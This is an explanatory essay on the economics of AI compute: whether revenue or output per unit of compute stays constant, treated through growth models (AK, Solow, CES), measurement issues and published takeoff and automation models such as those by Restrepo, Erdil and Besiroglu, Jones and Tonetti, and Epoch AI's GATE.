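# Whether output per unit of compute stays constant as AI compute grows

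## What would it mean for output per unit of compute to stay constant?

Output per unit of compute is the total output of AI systems divided by the compute in use. Compute is the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, and the industry measures it in chips, operations per second or electric power. The ratio matters because revenue from AI pays for more compute, which then earns more revenue. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, described this loop in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026): "Adoption drives revenue, and revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation."

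How fast the loop runs depends on how much revenue each added unit of compute earns. If the ten-millionth chip earns as much as the ten-thousandth, revenue can keep buying compute at the same rate however large the industry gets. If it earns less, growth that relies on revenue slows down unless something else makes up the difference. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on the gap between frontier models and cheaper ones, argues that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense. It treats how revenue scales with compute as an open question and calls for more work on it.

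Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build the loop into a model of AI progress in which output can be either GDP or the revenue of a single AI firm. They think the firm-level loop is clearly under way already, whatever happens to GDP.

Companies divide their compute between training, which produces a model, and inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. Inference output comes in tokens, which are fragments of text, and sellers usually quote prices per million tokens. Only inference serves customers today, while training brings in revenue later through better models. A company can therefore lower its current revenue per unit of compute by moving chips from inference to research, even if each chip still serving customers earns as much as before. Outsiders know little about how companies split their compute.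 Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, assume that research and training take about half of US AI compute and inference the other half.

### The AK model

Economists have a standard way to write down the assumption that every added unit earns as much as the last. In the AK model, output Y is proportional to the capital stock K:

Y = A × K

Here A is a constant, the output that each unit of capital yields. Suppose that people invest a fraction s of output in new capital and that a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year. Capital then grows by sY − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, which is also the growth rate of output:

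growth rate = s × A − δ

K no longer appears in the equation, so the growth rate doesn't depend on how much compute there is. Suppose a company earns $1 a year for each dollar of compute it holds, spends 60% of its revenue on new compute, and loses 20% of its compute each year to wear and obsolescence. Its compute and revenue both grow by 0.6 × 1 − 0.2, or 40% a year, whether it holds a billion dollars of compute or a trillion.

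Economists usually contrast the AK model with the Solow model, the standard model of economic growth. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Beyond the Solow Model* compares the two. In the Solow model, capital has diminishing returns, so more saving speeds up growth only for a while, and eventually only technological progress keeps the economy growing. In the AK model, saving alone sustains growth forever, as long as sA exceeds δ.

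*Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (Rebelo, 1990) defends the linear model as a benchmark. Rebelo noted that economists usually dismissed the model because labor and land have no apparent role in it. He showed that its main results hold in richer models as long as there is a "core" of capital goods whose production has constant returns and does not use, even indirectly, anything that people cannot accumulate. This condition is hard for compute to meet, because chip factories and data centers still need land and human labor, and the revenue comes from customers whose budgets do not grow just because more chips are installed.

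The textbook's simpler objection is that a worker with ten computers is not ten times as productive as a worker with one. It adds that constant returns are more plausible if K includes knowledge as well as equipment. The same choice about whether to include knowledge arises for AI, because chips are equipment and a trained model is closer to knowledge.

### Average output, marginal output and the returns exponent

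Average output is total output divided by all the compute in use. Marginal output is the extra output from one more unit. In the AK model the two are equal. To let them differ, the formula needs one more parameter, the returns exponent b:

output = A × compute^b

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses this form for an economy in which AI can do human work, with capital in place of compute. An exponent of 1 gives the AK model, and an exponent below 1 gives diminishing returns. The exponent b is an elasticity, meaning that output rises by b% when compute rises by 1%.

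Suppose b is 0.8 and one unit of compute earns $1 million a year. Ten units then earn 10^0.8, or about 6.3, times as much. Average output per unit falls by 37%, from $1 million to about $631,000. Marginal output is lower still, because in this formula it always equals b times the average. An eleventh unit would add about $500,000.

The gap between those two figures matters to anyone deciding whether to buy more chips. If a unit of compute costs $550,000 a year, the company in the example looks profitable on average but would lose money on the next unit it bought. An outsider can estimate the average from company accounts, but not the marginal figure, which is the one the loop depends on.

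Constant returns are also a boundary case. Cunningham and colleagues sort feedback loops by their strength, meaning the percentage by which a 1% rise in a stock speeds up the additions to it. If the strength is below one, the growth rate falls toward zero, and if it is above one, the growth rate rises. At exactly one, which they call a "knife-edge", growth stays exponential. An exponent of 0.95 would therefore produce a different kind of growth from an exponent of 1 over a long enough horizon, though nobody could tell the two apart from a few years of data.

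### Moving along the curve and shifting it

So far A has been a constant. In practice models improve, and a chip running a better model can do more valuable work than the same chip did a year earlier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) separates growth in compute from improvement in models by defining total AI labor as compute multiplied by computational efficiency. Better models shift the whole curve of output against compute upward, whereas more compute at a given model quality moves output along the curve.

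The shifts have been large, at least by technical measures. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training effort needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The estimates of algorithmic progress they collect range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on model scale and how much of the development process each estimate covers. These figures measure the compute needed to reach a given performance, so they can't be used to estimate how much more customers will pay.

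Even a modest rise in A can hide diminishing returns. According to Friar, OpenAI's compute and revenue each roughly tripled every year from 2023 to 2025, so the ratio between them hardly moved. That pattern fits constant returns with no change in A, but it also fits an exponent of 0.8 if better models raised A by 25% a year. At that exponent, tripling compute cuts output per unit of compute by 20%, and a 25% rise in A restores it. An exponent of 0.5 fits too, if A rose by 73% a year. The two series don't show which of these is right, or even that compute drove the revenue, since revenue also determines how much compute a company can afford.

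The two cases lead to different results once the improvement in models slows. If compute tripled again with no better models, revenue per unit of compute would stay the same at an exponent of 1 but fall by 42% at an exponent of 0.5.

Part of the rise in A comes from compute, because companies run training and experiments on chips that could otherwise serve customers. Whether the resulting improvement counts as part of the return on compute depends on the question. A forecast of whether a company can pay for its next data centers should include it, and a steady ratio is reassuring there whatever produced it. If the forecast has compute growing faster than research can improve the models, it should use b alone.

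Growth in A can also do more than offset a falling return. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) considers machines that substitute perfectly for labor, where A becomes the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output then grows exponentially if A is fixed, and faster than exponentially if A rises.

### The answer depends on the units

Output and compute can each be measured in several ways, and the choice can determine whether output per unit of compute rises or falls. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that between 2023 and 2025 the annual rental value of all US AI compute rose roughly sixfold, from about $37 billion to $219 billion. Over the same period, physical compute rose almost tenfold, and their index of quality-adjusted output rose by a factor of more than 500. By these estimates, the rental value of a unit of physical compute fell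 by about 40%, while the quality-adjusted output from that unit rose more than fiftyfold.

Most of that second figure comes from the price index behind it. Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest price per million tokens at each level of performance on benchmarks (standardized tests for AI models). That price fell by about 97% a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so they adjusted the decline to 94%, meaning a dollar bought about 16 times as much inference as a year before. They acknowledge that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain and that many users run overpowered models on simple tasks. Their index is best read as a measure of how far the curve shifted, and the monetary value of that shift is unknown.

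Their accounts also can't be used to test whether revenue keeps up with compute. They lacked good data on margins, so they assumed that revenue from AI services is 1.5 times the cost of inference compute. This assumption makes revenue per dollar of inference compute constant in their figures.

Revenue is a useful measure of output because it pays for chips. But it leaves out the free tiers that many people use, and it falls when competition drives prices down, even if the models do the same work. Counting completed tasks avoids the price problem, but unless the tasks are weighted, a one-line email counts as much as a week of programming. Counting tokens is worse, since a model that takes twice as many words to reach the same answer would appear to have doubled its output.

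Compute, the denominator, is also hard to measure. The most common physical unit is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia chip that was the industry's main chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, converts other chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy because a chip's real performance can differ from its specifications. Inference, for example, also depends on memory and the links between chips, and in November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate index of inference performance that accounts for them.

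Gigawatts are easier to observe, but newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt in 2025 provided more compute than a gigawatt in 2023. A figure in gigawatts also depends on whether it counts the rated power of the chips or the power drawn by the whole data center, which is roughly twice as high. Dollars have a similar problem, because a dollar buys more computing power in some chips than in others. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia earns a relatively high margin on its chips, so they deliver less performance per dollar than some custom designs. A company that switches to cheaper custom chips can raise its revenue per dollar of compute while its revenue per operation stays the same.

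A company's compute may mean what it owns or what it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* counts the chips that developers use for research, training and inference, rather than the chips they own.

Dollars of revenue per dollar of compute is the natural measure for the financing loop, since companies buy chips at market prices and cheaper chips can make up for lower earnings per operation. Quality-adjusted output per operation is a better measure of whether more computation gets more work done. Converting a finding from one measure to the other requires a price to connect them.

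### Three uses of extra compute

A company with more chips can run more copies of the models it already has. Epoch AI argues that, ignoring price effects, doubling inference compute doubles output, because twice as many copies do twice the work. This is the purest case of moving along the curve. It is also where saturation would appear, because the company must find customers for the new copies and the most valuable uses may already be taken.

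The company can instead spend more compute on each task. A model can reason longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the one that passes a check. The number of tasks stays the same but the results are better, so the gain shows up only in a measure of output that includes quality, or in the price of better answers.

A developer can also use compute to train better models, which changes how much output every copy it runs afterward produces from a given amount of compute. Training and inference compute can substitute for each other to some extent. A developer can train a small model for longer than would otherwise be economical, or teach it from a larger model's outputs, to get the same performance with less compute per answer. Epoch AI roughly estimates, with substantial uncertainty, that ten times the training compute reduces the inference compute needed for the same performance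 about tenfold. This tradeoff typically holds over a few orders of magnitude, and beyond that each further increase in training compute saves less.

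## Why do some models make output grow in step with compute?

A company that runs twice as many copies of an AI model gets twice the output only if nothing else runs short. Several economists have modeled economies where nothing else runs short because AI can do all the work that people do now. They derive constant or increasing returns from assumptions rather than measurements of AI, so their models are most useful for showing what would have to be true for output per unit of compute to hold steady.

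### The replication argument

Economists usually expect capital to have diminishing returns because some other input stays fixed. If a factory doubles its machines but not its staff, each worker has twice as many machines to run, and the extra machines add less. But building a second copy of the factory, with equally skilled workers, should double the output. This replication argument is the usual reason for assuming a returns exponent of 1 when all inputs grow together.

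Investment normally buys machines but not workers, so it can't double every input to production. AI that could do every job would remove that limit. Twice the compute would run twice as many AI workers, and if investors also doubled the buildings, tools and power plants, each worker would have as much equipment as before.

In their review of explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30% a year, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much investment it would take. They assume that AI workers can substitute for human ones, that doubling both workers and other capital doubles output, and that technology stays fixed. Growth then depends on the cost of an AI worker, which they put at about $15,000, using hardware prices of the time and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations per second. At that cost, the economy would pass 30% growth if it invested about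 a fifth of its output. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast.

Erdil and Besiroglu also raise a difficulty with the argument. When the human population doubles, the number of consumers doubles too. Doubling the workforce with AI adds no consumers, so each person has to consume twice as much. They reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology. This addresses whether people could consume more, but not how much they would pay for each addition, which is what matters if revenue has to buy the next chips.

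### Hanson's model and the price of computers

An early model of this kind produces very fast growth without constant returns. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, modified a standard growth model so that machines could take over human jobs. In his main example, the exponents in the production function are 0.25 for labor, 0.02 for ordinary computers, and 0.5 for all other capital. These add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Hanson chose diminishing returns to keep his estimates conservative.

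He also assumed that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, that general technology improves by 1% a year, and that computer prices halve every two years. While machines are too expensive to replace people, the economy grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once they are cheap enough to do human jobs, it grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. Growth speeds up because the labor term, which had grown only as fast as the population, can then grow as fast as people can afford machines. If customers still insist on humans for some services, so that human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months.

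In this model, output grows more slowly than the number of machines. Hanson's equations imply that in the fast phase the stock of computers doubles about every ten months, while output doubles every 18. Output per machine therefore halves every two years, the same rate at which the price of a machine falls. Output per dollar of computers stays constant only because each dollar buys more and more computing. If computer prices stopped falling, the equations would give growth of about 4% a year, even if machines did all the work. Wages in the model fall along with computer prices, unless people place a special value on human service.

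Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. Lowering the exponent on human labor from 0.25 to 0.241, and raising the exponent on machines by the same amount, cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24, growth kept accelerating instead of settling at a steady rate.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives constant returns to compute itself. He considers an economy that has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. For each kind of work:

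work done = human labor + compute / α

Here α is the compute needed to do one person's work in the same time. If α is 4, four units of compute replace one worker. A large α can represent a job where people value the human touch, because Restrepo assumes that enough extra compute can make up for its absence. He also assumes that compute grows without limit and that doing twice as much of every kind of work doubles output.

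Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Output can't keep growing unless the amount of bottleneck work grows too, or the value of that work rises without limit. He suggests energy production, logistics and scientific research as examples. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without becoming ever more valuable. His examples include crafts, hospitality and, possibly, academic economics.

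AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, even if people remain relatively better at some of it. If only people do one bottleneck task, then as compute grows, the other tasks expand while this one stays fixed, so one more unit of it becomes increasingly valuable. Producing that unit with AI takes α units of compute, and α has an upper limit. At some point the unit is worth more than the compute it requires, so it makes sense to move compute into the task. This reasoning doesn't apply to supplementary work, which may never become valuable enough to justify the compute.

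To see how this affects the return on compute, suppose output is the square root of the product of two kinds of work, so both are bottlenecks. AI does the first kind, using one unit of compute per unit of work. A hundred people do the second, which AI could do using four units of compute per unit of work.

| Compute | Output if only people can do the second task | Output if AI can do it too | Marginal output of compute, people only | Marginal output of compute, AI too |
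|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 200 | 200 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,600 | 400 | 500 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 10,100 | 0.025 | 0.25 |

Up to 400 units of compute, it is cheaper to leave the second task to people. Output depends on compute multiplied by labor and grows with the square root of compute, so each added unit raises output by less than the last. Past 400 units, AI also does some of the second task. Each worker there now frees four units of compute for other work, so a hundred workers are equivalent to 400 units. Labor now adds to compute instead of multiplying it. Output becomes 0.25 × (compute + 400), and each added unit of compute raises it by the same amount, 0.25.

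Restrepo proves that, with no other technological progress, output grows at the same rate as compute in the long run for any production function that meets his assumptions. Output then equals a constant times the sum of compute and the compute equivalent of human labor, plus a limited contribution from supplementary work that AI never takes over.

Average output per unit of compute still falls in the example, from 0.5 at 400 units to about 0.31 at 1,600 and 0.25 at 40,000, because the hundred workers' fixed contribution is spread over more compute. The average can therefore fall even when each added unit of compute adds the same output, at least while people still account for much of the total.

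The marginal value of compute also depends on whether the algorithms or the compute comes first. If algorithms are ready early and compute is scarce, the marginal value declines smoothly and then levels off. If compute is plentiful and the algorithms arrive late, the marginal value can jump. In the example, if AI learned the second task only when compute had reached 1,600, one more unit of compute would suddenly add 0.25 instead of 0.125.

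But workers' wages in the example would drop from 2 to 1 that day and stay at 1 however much compute the economy added. In general, Restrepo finds that a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace them. People who do supplementary work that AI never takes over earn less than that, since otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable. Labor's share of income approaches zero as compute grows. In the example, it falls from 50% at 400 units of compute to about 1% at 40,000.

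Restrepo nevertheless concludes that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so a competitive market can't pay workers as a whole less than that. He acknowledges that the proof fails if the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources. For example, Trammell and Korinek show that if the supply of land is fixed and machines substitute perfectly for labor, wages fall when technology improves only the machines. Restrepo's baseline is also an economy without any compute. In *Discussion*, a comment on his chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

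### When AI also does the research

Restrepo extends the model to an economy where AI also does all scientific work. More compute then improves technology as well as doing more work, so output grows faster than compute. The exponent on compute is 1 plus a term that is smaller when new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of about 0.32 for the comparable term in the US economy, which would make the exponent about 1.32. If compute grew by 10% a year, output would then grow by about 13% a year.

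Growth stays steady in this version because Restrepo takes the growth rate of compute as given. Erdil and Besiroglu instead assume that output is reinvested in the inputs, so the same kind of increasing returns makes growth accelerate. This happens as long as the combined exponent on the inputs that investment can expand is above 0.68, because better technology can offset diminishing returns to those inputs. Diminishing returns to compute and equipment alone would therefore not rule out accelerating growth, provided AI can take over research.

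Taking compute as given also ignores who pays for it. Thompson and colleagues point out that AI may be able to do a task but cost far more than a person. If costs fall slowly, they argue, the economy could settle at a point where compute stops growing, well before AI has taken over the bottlenecks. Restrepo's result that output grows in step with compute would not apply then, because it requires compute to keep growing until AI does all the bottleneck work.

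### Training once and running many copies

In *Train once, deploy many*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue for increasing returns on the grounds that a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Extra compute can therefore both increase the number of copies and make every copy better. This argument does not require AI to do scientific research.

They begin with two assumptions about training compute T and inference compute I. With a given model, doubling I doubles output. And a developer can use ten times less training compute and still get the same output by using 10^c times more inference compute. Applying this trade repeatedly turns all the training compute into an equivalent amount of inference compute, which leaves:

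output ∝ I × T^c

Suppose c is 1 and a developer uses 10^26 operations for training and the same number for inference. Doubling either one alone doubles output. Doubling both doubles total compute and quadruples output. For other values of c, doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1+c). In the formula output = A × compute^b, b is 1 for the compute used to run copies, and A rises with the compute used for training.

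Epoch AI's rough estimate, a tenfold saving for a tenfold increase, corresponds to a c of 1, but the evidence behind it is mixed. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* lists how far each known technique can trade one kind of compute for the other. Training a small model for unusually long can use up to 1.2 orders of magnitude more training compute to save 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute, so c averages about 0.6. Sampling many answers and checking them with little compute can replace three orders of magnitude of training compute with six of inference compute, a c of 2.

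Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that c is about 1.4, based on scores on a science benchmark. That looks too high, because models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,300), which corresponds to a c of about 1.2. The philosopher Toby Ord compared OpenAI's charts for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, with its charts for inference, and his reading implies a c of about 0.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis.

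Any positive c gives increasing returns, so these disagreements affect only how strongly returns increase. The range over which training and inference compute can be traded off matters more, but Epoch AI shows that even a limited range is enough if both grow together, because their ratio then stays within that range. Efficiency still can't improve forever, because producing a token must take at least about one operation. More training also eventually stops making a model better at any given task. The essay concludes that increasing returns would last for some number of doublings but doesn't estimate how many.

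The essay also describes a simplified economy where chips make more chips, nothing wears out, and all output goes back into production. Each time the stock of chips doubles, the compute behind the best model doubles too, so the growth rate doubles if c is 1. Growth keeps accelerating until the trade between training and inference breaks down.

All of this holds only at stable prices, and the essay sets price effects aside. If doubling compute quadrupled output but only doubled revenue, revenue would just keep pace with compute. If c were 0.5 and buyers responded the same way, revenue per unit of compute would fall by about 16% with each doubling of compute.

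### Objections and replies

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine objections to explosive growth and judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. Overall, they consider explosive growth this century about as likely as not if AI can automate nearly everything. Explosive growth is a weaker claim than constant returns, because an economy could grow by 30% a year for a decade and then run into a limit.

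The replication argument requires land, energy and materials to grow along with compute, and Thompson and colleagues note that AI would have to replace these inputs as well as labor for Restrepo's results to hold. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that physical inputs can still grow a lot. By their figures, energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, and built-up land almost a hundredfold. But at 30% growth a year, an economy that needed land in proportion to its output would use up a hundredfold margin in less than 18 years.

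Land limits output less if people can economize on it. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where land and other natural resources earn 5% of income, roughly the upper end of their share today, and machines can do everything else. Doubling all inputs except land then raises output by 93%, rather than the 100% that constant returns would give. Growth would eventually stop without technological progress, but with it the long-run growth rate is 20 times the rate of progress. Progress of 1% a year would therefore produce growth of 20% a year, much faster than today's.

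The speed of construction could also limit growth. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, where output grew by around 10% a year for long periods and by 15% in the best years. They argue that growth could reach double the best of these rates if AI helps with construction. But China was catching up with technology that other countries already had, so its growth is limited evidence of how fast an economy at the technological frontier could expand.

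The models depend most on the premise of full automation. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that if AI takes over tasks gradually over 80 years, even a 10,000-fold rise in output would not be explosive. They find such a delay implausible, because the largest gap anyone has seriously proposed between the first economic effects of AI and full automation is about ten orders of magnitude of training compute. They expect better chips, better algorithms and more spending to close that gap within 30 to 40 years at most.

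People may also have to keep supervising AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues against Restrepo that the real bottleneck is the cost of having humans verify AI's work. If companies add AI workers faster than people can check them, some of the added output only looks useful. Restrepo's definition of AGI excludes this problem because it covers every kind of work, including checking. Erdil and Besiroglu think mistakes and misaligned goals could plausibly block explosive growth if these problems kept people in charge of a quarter of all tasks and other work was a poor substitute for those tasks. They consider that combination unlikely.

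But growth might not require complete automation. Thompson and colleagues show that output can rise without limit even if AI never does some tasks, as long as the tasks it does can partly substitute for the rest. They are more skeptical of the assumption about demand. Restrepo's production function covers what people want as well as what the economy can make, so constant returns imply that people who become ten times richer buy ten times as much of everything. In practice, richer people shift their spending toward health care, education, entertainment and similar things. They can also have enough of a good, or want it only because others don't have it.

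Erdil and Besiroglu address a related objection, that people will always want humans to provide some services. In a pessimistic case, people insist on humans for a quarter of all tasks, and the other tasks are poor substitutes for those. Even with unlimited AI output on everything else, the economy grows only eightfold. That is enough for about eight years of explosive growth, after which further compute adds almost nothing.

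## How do tasks that AI cannot do lower the return to extra compute?

If people have to keep doing some tasks, there can be a ceiling on output that no amount of compute will lift. How high the ceiling is depends on how well the work AI does can make up for the work it can't do. Economists usually describe this with a constant-elasticity production function:

output = [a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × other inputs^ρ]^(1/ρ)

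The weight a reflects how much of the work uses compute. The other inputs can be human labor, buildings or anything else that compute does not supply. The parameter ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers switch between inputs. If the price of compute falls 1% relative to the other inputs, producers increase their use of compute relative to those inputs by σ%. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough compute can make up for a shortage of anything else. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

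Suppose σ is 0.5, so ρ is −1, and that output is 1 when there is one unit of each input.

| Weight on compute | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Here the returns exponent falls as compute grows. With a weight of 0.5, 1% more compute initially raises output by 0.5%, but after compute has grown tenfold, another 1% raises output by only 0.09%. In a competitive market, this exponent equals the share of income that goes to compute, so it is observable in principle.

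The results depend heavily on σ. If σ is 1 and the weight is still 0.5, ten times the compute raises output 3.2 times, and output has no ceiling. If σ is 2, it raises output 4.3 times, and output becomes proportional to compute as compute keeps growing. Constant returns are therefore possible even if the other inputs never grow, but only if compute can fully replace them.

### Two models of AI takeoff

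In takeoff models, AI takes over more tasks as it improves, so the weight on compute changes. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson (2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned from doing it in 2020. More training compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks, but replacing the workers also requires enough compute to run the AI at the necessary scale. If people write a billion emails a day, for example, AI has to write more than a billion equally useful ones before it can take over email. The displaced workers then move to other tasks, which raises the number of AI systems needed to replace people there.

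Even unlimited cognitive labor would raise GDP only about fourfold in Davidson's model if technology and the stock of physical capital stayed the same. Going from 100 billion to a trillion human-level AI systems might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two. The production function gives the ceiling as

highest possible gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the share of income earned by the input that becomes unlimited. If cognitive labor earned half of all income, a fourfold ceiling would correspond to a σ of about 0.67. At 0.3 the ceiling would be only 1.35, and at 0.75 it would be 8.

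Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses a similar structure in its model of the world economy. AI automates no new tasks until training compute passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase adds the same share of tasks, until AI can do all of them. Inference can partly replace training, so an AI system can also do tasks that would normally need ten times its training compute if it uses 10 to 100 times as much compute to run. Even without this substitution, harder tasks take more compute to run.

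A hypothetical planner then divides the running compute among the tasks AI can do. As in Restrepo's model, the compute on each task counts as extra workers. The constant-elasticity function combines all the tasks into a total labor input.

By default, *GATE* sets ρ to −0.65, or a σ of about 0.61. Epoch AI took this value from published estimates for whole economies, and users can set ρ anywhere from −5 to −0.2. The table applies the model's equations to an economy where AI has unlimited compute to run on but can do only a third of the tasks.

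| ρ | σ | Highest gain in labor input if workers stay put | Highest gain if displaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.08 times | 1.6 times |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 7.6 times | 11 times |

GDP rises by less than labor input until physical capital catches up. At the default settings, a 2.8-fold gain in labor input would about double GDP.

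The planner also decides how much to invest in chips and research, and Epoch AI cautions against reading these choices as a forecast. The planner counts all the benefits of research, whereas a real company captures only a fraction of them. In the basic version, the planner also knows in advance how much compute each stage of automation requires. Epoch AI says these assumptions could lead the model to substantially overstate growth, and offers options that lower the return to research and make the future uncertain. But the model leaves out any effect of AI on technology outside computing, which could make its growth estimates too low.

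### The weak-links argument

If σ is below 1, total output can't exceed what the scarcest task allows. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links and argue that they will make any AI-driven acceleration slow. They set σ at 0.3, mainly because most estimates of substitution between capital and labor fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates should be higher than σ because they include the effect of firms automating more tasks. They also point out that computers earn a smaller share of US income than in 2000, despite enormous growth in computing power.

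Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP. The formula above implies that infinite productivity in everything software does now would raise GDP by about 2% if σ were 0.5, and by less than 1% if it were 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider cognitive work that earns a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in all of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth at a σ of 0.3 and by half at 0.5, and would multiply GDP by 3.4 at 0.75. Their model multiplies machine productivity by the number of machines, so unlimited compute for these tasks would have the same effect.

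They estimate that US businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with the same improvements in machines. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, instead of reaching 42%. That share is also the returns exponent on capital, so by 2023 adding more machines would have barely raised output.

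The 87% figure depends on some rough inputs. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each one was in each decade. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. But if automation was half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that minimum drops to 0.1 points, which would greatly weaken the historical argument. The result also varies with σ. When σ is 0.1, the lost growth is at least 57%.

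Jones and Tonetti simulate two future economies. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of US business, and growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the second, all machines improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and output explodes before 2060 unless people must always do some tasks. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year in both economies.

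These numbers are preliminary and have changed between versions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay published before the March version of the paper, cites a forecast that output would be only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that by July, the fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because automation would come earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

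Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same reasoning to a lab with a fixed research budget. Suppose the lab spends a third of its budget on machines and σ is 0.5. If the machines became infinitely productive at what they already do, research would progress 2.25 times as fast. The formula above would give 1.5 because it holds the other inputs fixed. The lab, however, can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. If AI could do only half of the machines' work, with microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings doing the rest, research would progress 1.44 times as fast.

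Widening the range of tasks that machines can do has a much larger effect. If infinitely productive machines also did a quarter of the researchers' tasks, progress could be up to 4 times as fast, and if they did over 90%, up to 225 times. For a tenfold acceleration, machines would have to do about half of the researchers' tasks, even if they were infinitely productive at each one.

Jones bases his σ on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, in which the median estimate was about 0.5. That study looked at differences between the people on a team, and it is uncertain whether the same number applies when AI replaces people. He also points out that a computer can do in a minute a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced at anything like that rate.

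He thinks the bottlenecks could also compound. Even if AI greatly sped up some fields of research, the fields that lagged would hold back productivity across the economy. Pure mathematics and software design involve little besides thinking, so he expects AI to speed them up far more than drug development or particle physics.

### Compute and researchers inside AI labs

AI research also needs experiments, which use compute. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a lab increases its inference compute much faster than its human staff, each additional unit of that compute becomes less valuable for research. Data and the chips for experiments and training can also run short. How much this matters depends on whether careful thinking can replace experiments. Researchers might choose their experiments better or learn more from small ones, or they might have to test every promising idea at large scale.

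Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for research compute and human researchers. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They compared the ratio of compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. If labs respond to cheaper compute by buying much more of it per employee, compute and researchers are substitutes.

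Measured this way, σ is 2.58, well above 1. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and labs bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

But frontier models also grew, so an experiment at close to full scale needed more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of such experiments a lab can afford as the input. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, and they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

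Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either estimate. They had better data for the first, but accounting for the size of training runs changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first were correctly specified. The second depends on an assumption that could be badly wrong. They had a figure for how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024, and they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments each lab could run, which is one of the two inputs they wanted to compare. Some of the wages are also estimates from job postings and salary websites.

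AI may learn to do researchers' work while the stock of chips stays fixed. In that case, if σ is well above 1, growing numbers of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress, provided new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is near zero, a shortage of experiments would soon limit how much additional AI researchers could contribute.

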